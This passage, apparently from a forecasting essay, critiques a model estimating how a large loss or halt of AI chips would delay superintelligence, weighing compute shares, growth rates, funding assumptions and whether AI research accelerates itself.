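The model assumes that the leading developer normally uses 37% of its compute to serve customers. If the developer has 15 of every 100 chips in the country, about 9.5 of them do research. If 90 of the 100 are lost and the project receives nine of the remaining ten, it has nearly as many research chips as the developer had before. It would still lack the growth it had expected, but it would avoid the sudden tenfold cut.

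If the country stopped making chips but kept its installed ones, the same policy would give the project 90 chips for research instead of 9.5. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the project would have needed about two and a half years to gain that many by normal expansion. The author points out that a halt could therefore speed up the leading project for a time if it prompted a government to adopt this policy.

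Nine tenths is a very high share, though. If the project received 40% of the surviving chips, the earlier guess for one developer expanding at its rivals' expense, it would have four chips for research, or 42% of what it had. It would also need time to adapt its software to unfamiliar chips and to move work between sites.

The calculation also leaves out everyone who loses chips. Rival developers, universities and the customers whose payments fund the next round of purchases would have almost no compute. The leading project would keep its pace, but it could no longer borrow ideas from the others. National AI progress would slow by more than the project's own results suggest.

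### Is one to five years a sound estimate?

Overall, the author puts the delay at roughly one to five years. If the losses come in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is at most three years in every combination tried.

A comment on the tenfold-cut analysis gives a wider range, with a delay of about 7.5 years if the leading developer loses 90% of its present and future compute and chip output is also disrupted. The delay shrinks to six months as the loss gets closer to when superintelligence would have finished training. The commenter had posted a model of such losses the same day, probably this one, so the comment is not independent support.

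Both figures could be right, because the range of one to five years summarizes many cases, while 7.5 years is the result of a severe and early loss. The decline to six months matches the freeze runs, where a later freeze also caused a much shorter delay.

However, 7.5 years looks short compared with those runs. Freezing compute in 2027 delayed the Automated Coder by nine years without destroying any chips. The tenfold-cut analysis also suggests a longer delay. The final year of work on frozen compute would take six years after such a cut, a delay of five years rather than three. One likely reason for the difference is that the destruction model allows some new chips to keep arriving, while the other two calculations allow none. The models also start from different forecasts.

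#### The growth forecast

The destruction model uses a published forecast of growth in the world's compute. If actual growth is slower, lost chips take longer to replace. Assuming the loss doesn't affect chip production, regaining the original stock after a 90% loss would take 19 months at 1.5-fold annual growth, instead of eight at 2.5-fold. Slower growth also shortens the delay from a halt, because fewer chips would have been made without one. The tenfold gap between the two delays could therefore narrow considerably.

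Growth could slow even in peacetime if investors fund expansion in steps, as Epoch AI expects.

#### How investors would react

The author expects an attack to strongly discourage private funding of data centres, but assumes in the model that a government would pay whatever was needed to keep to the original schedule.

The finding that losing installed chips matters little depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose that, after a 90% loss, the country added chips at half the old rate and never increased that rate. Regaining the original stock would then take about two years instead of eight months, and the stock would fall further behind its old path every year, as it would under a partial halt in production.

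Developers would also have lost most of the capacity that earns their revenue, although higher prices would make up some of the loss. A government could replace the lost revenue, as states have done in wartime, but not quickly if it also had to rebuild power supplies and data centres.

#### Whether an intelligence explosion follows

The conclusion that chip losses can only delay superintelligence depends on AI research accelerating itself. The author thinks that once this begins, algorithms will improve too fast for any shortage of chips to hold them back for long.

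The model takes its software assumptions from the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, whose own results are less certain. In its median case, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last if AI improves only in research judgement. The doublings get faster in the 38% of simulations mentioned earlier, but only 17% show an acceleration as strong as the project's previous model assumed.

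Ho and Whitfill describe why the direct evidence is also weak. Counts of published papers, one measure of research effort, leave out ideas borrowed from other fields, and figures for a single company's staff and compute leave out research done elsewhere. Measures of research output often assume that software has improved at a constant rate, which would hide any acceleration that had already begun.

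Without such an acceleration, the delay could be far longer than five years. In the comparison above, which leaves out AI researchers, a developer that loses nine tenths of its chips and gets no more takes 45 years to increase its accumulated effective compute a hundredfold. The surviving chips would wear out long before then, so the developer would probably never reach that level unless production restarted.

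Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's equations, so they would share the same weaknesses even if growth and funding were forecast correctly. The project says that only some of its parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Lifland also notes that the model ignores a switch to research that needs more labour and fewer experiments. Developers would have a strong reason to make that switch after losing most of their chips, and it would shorten the delays in both analyses.
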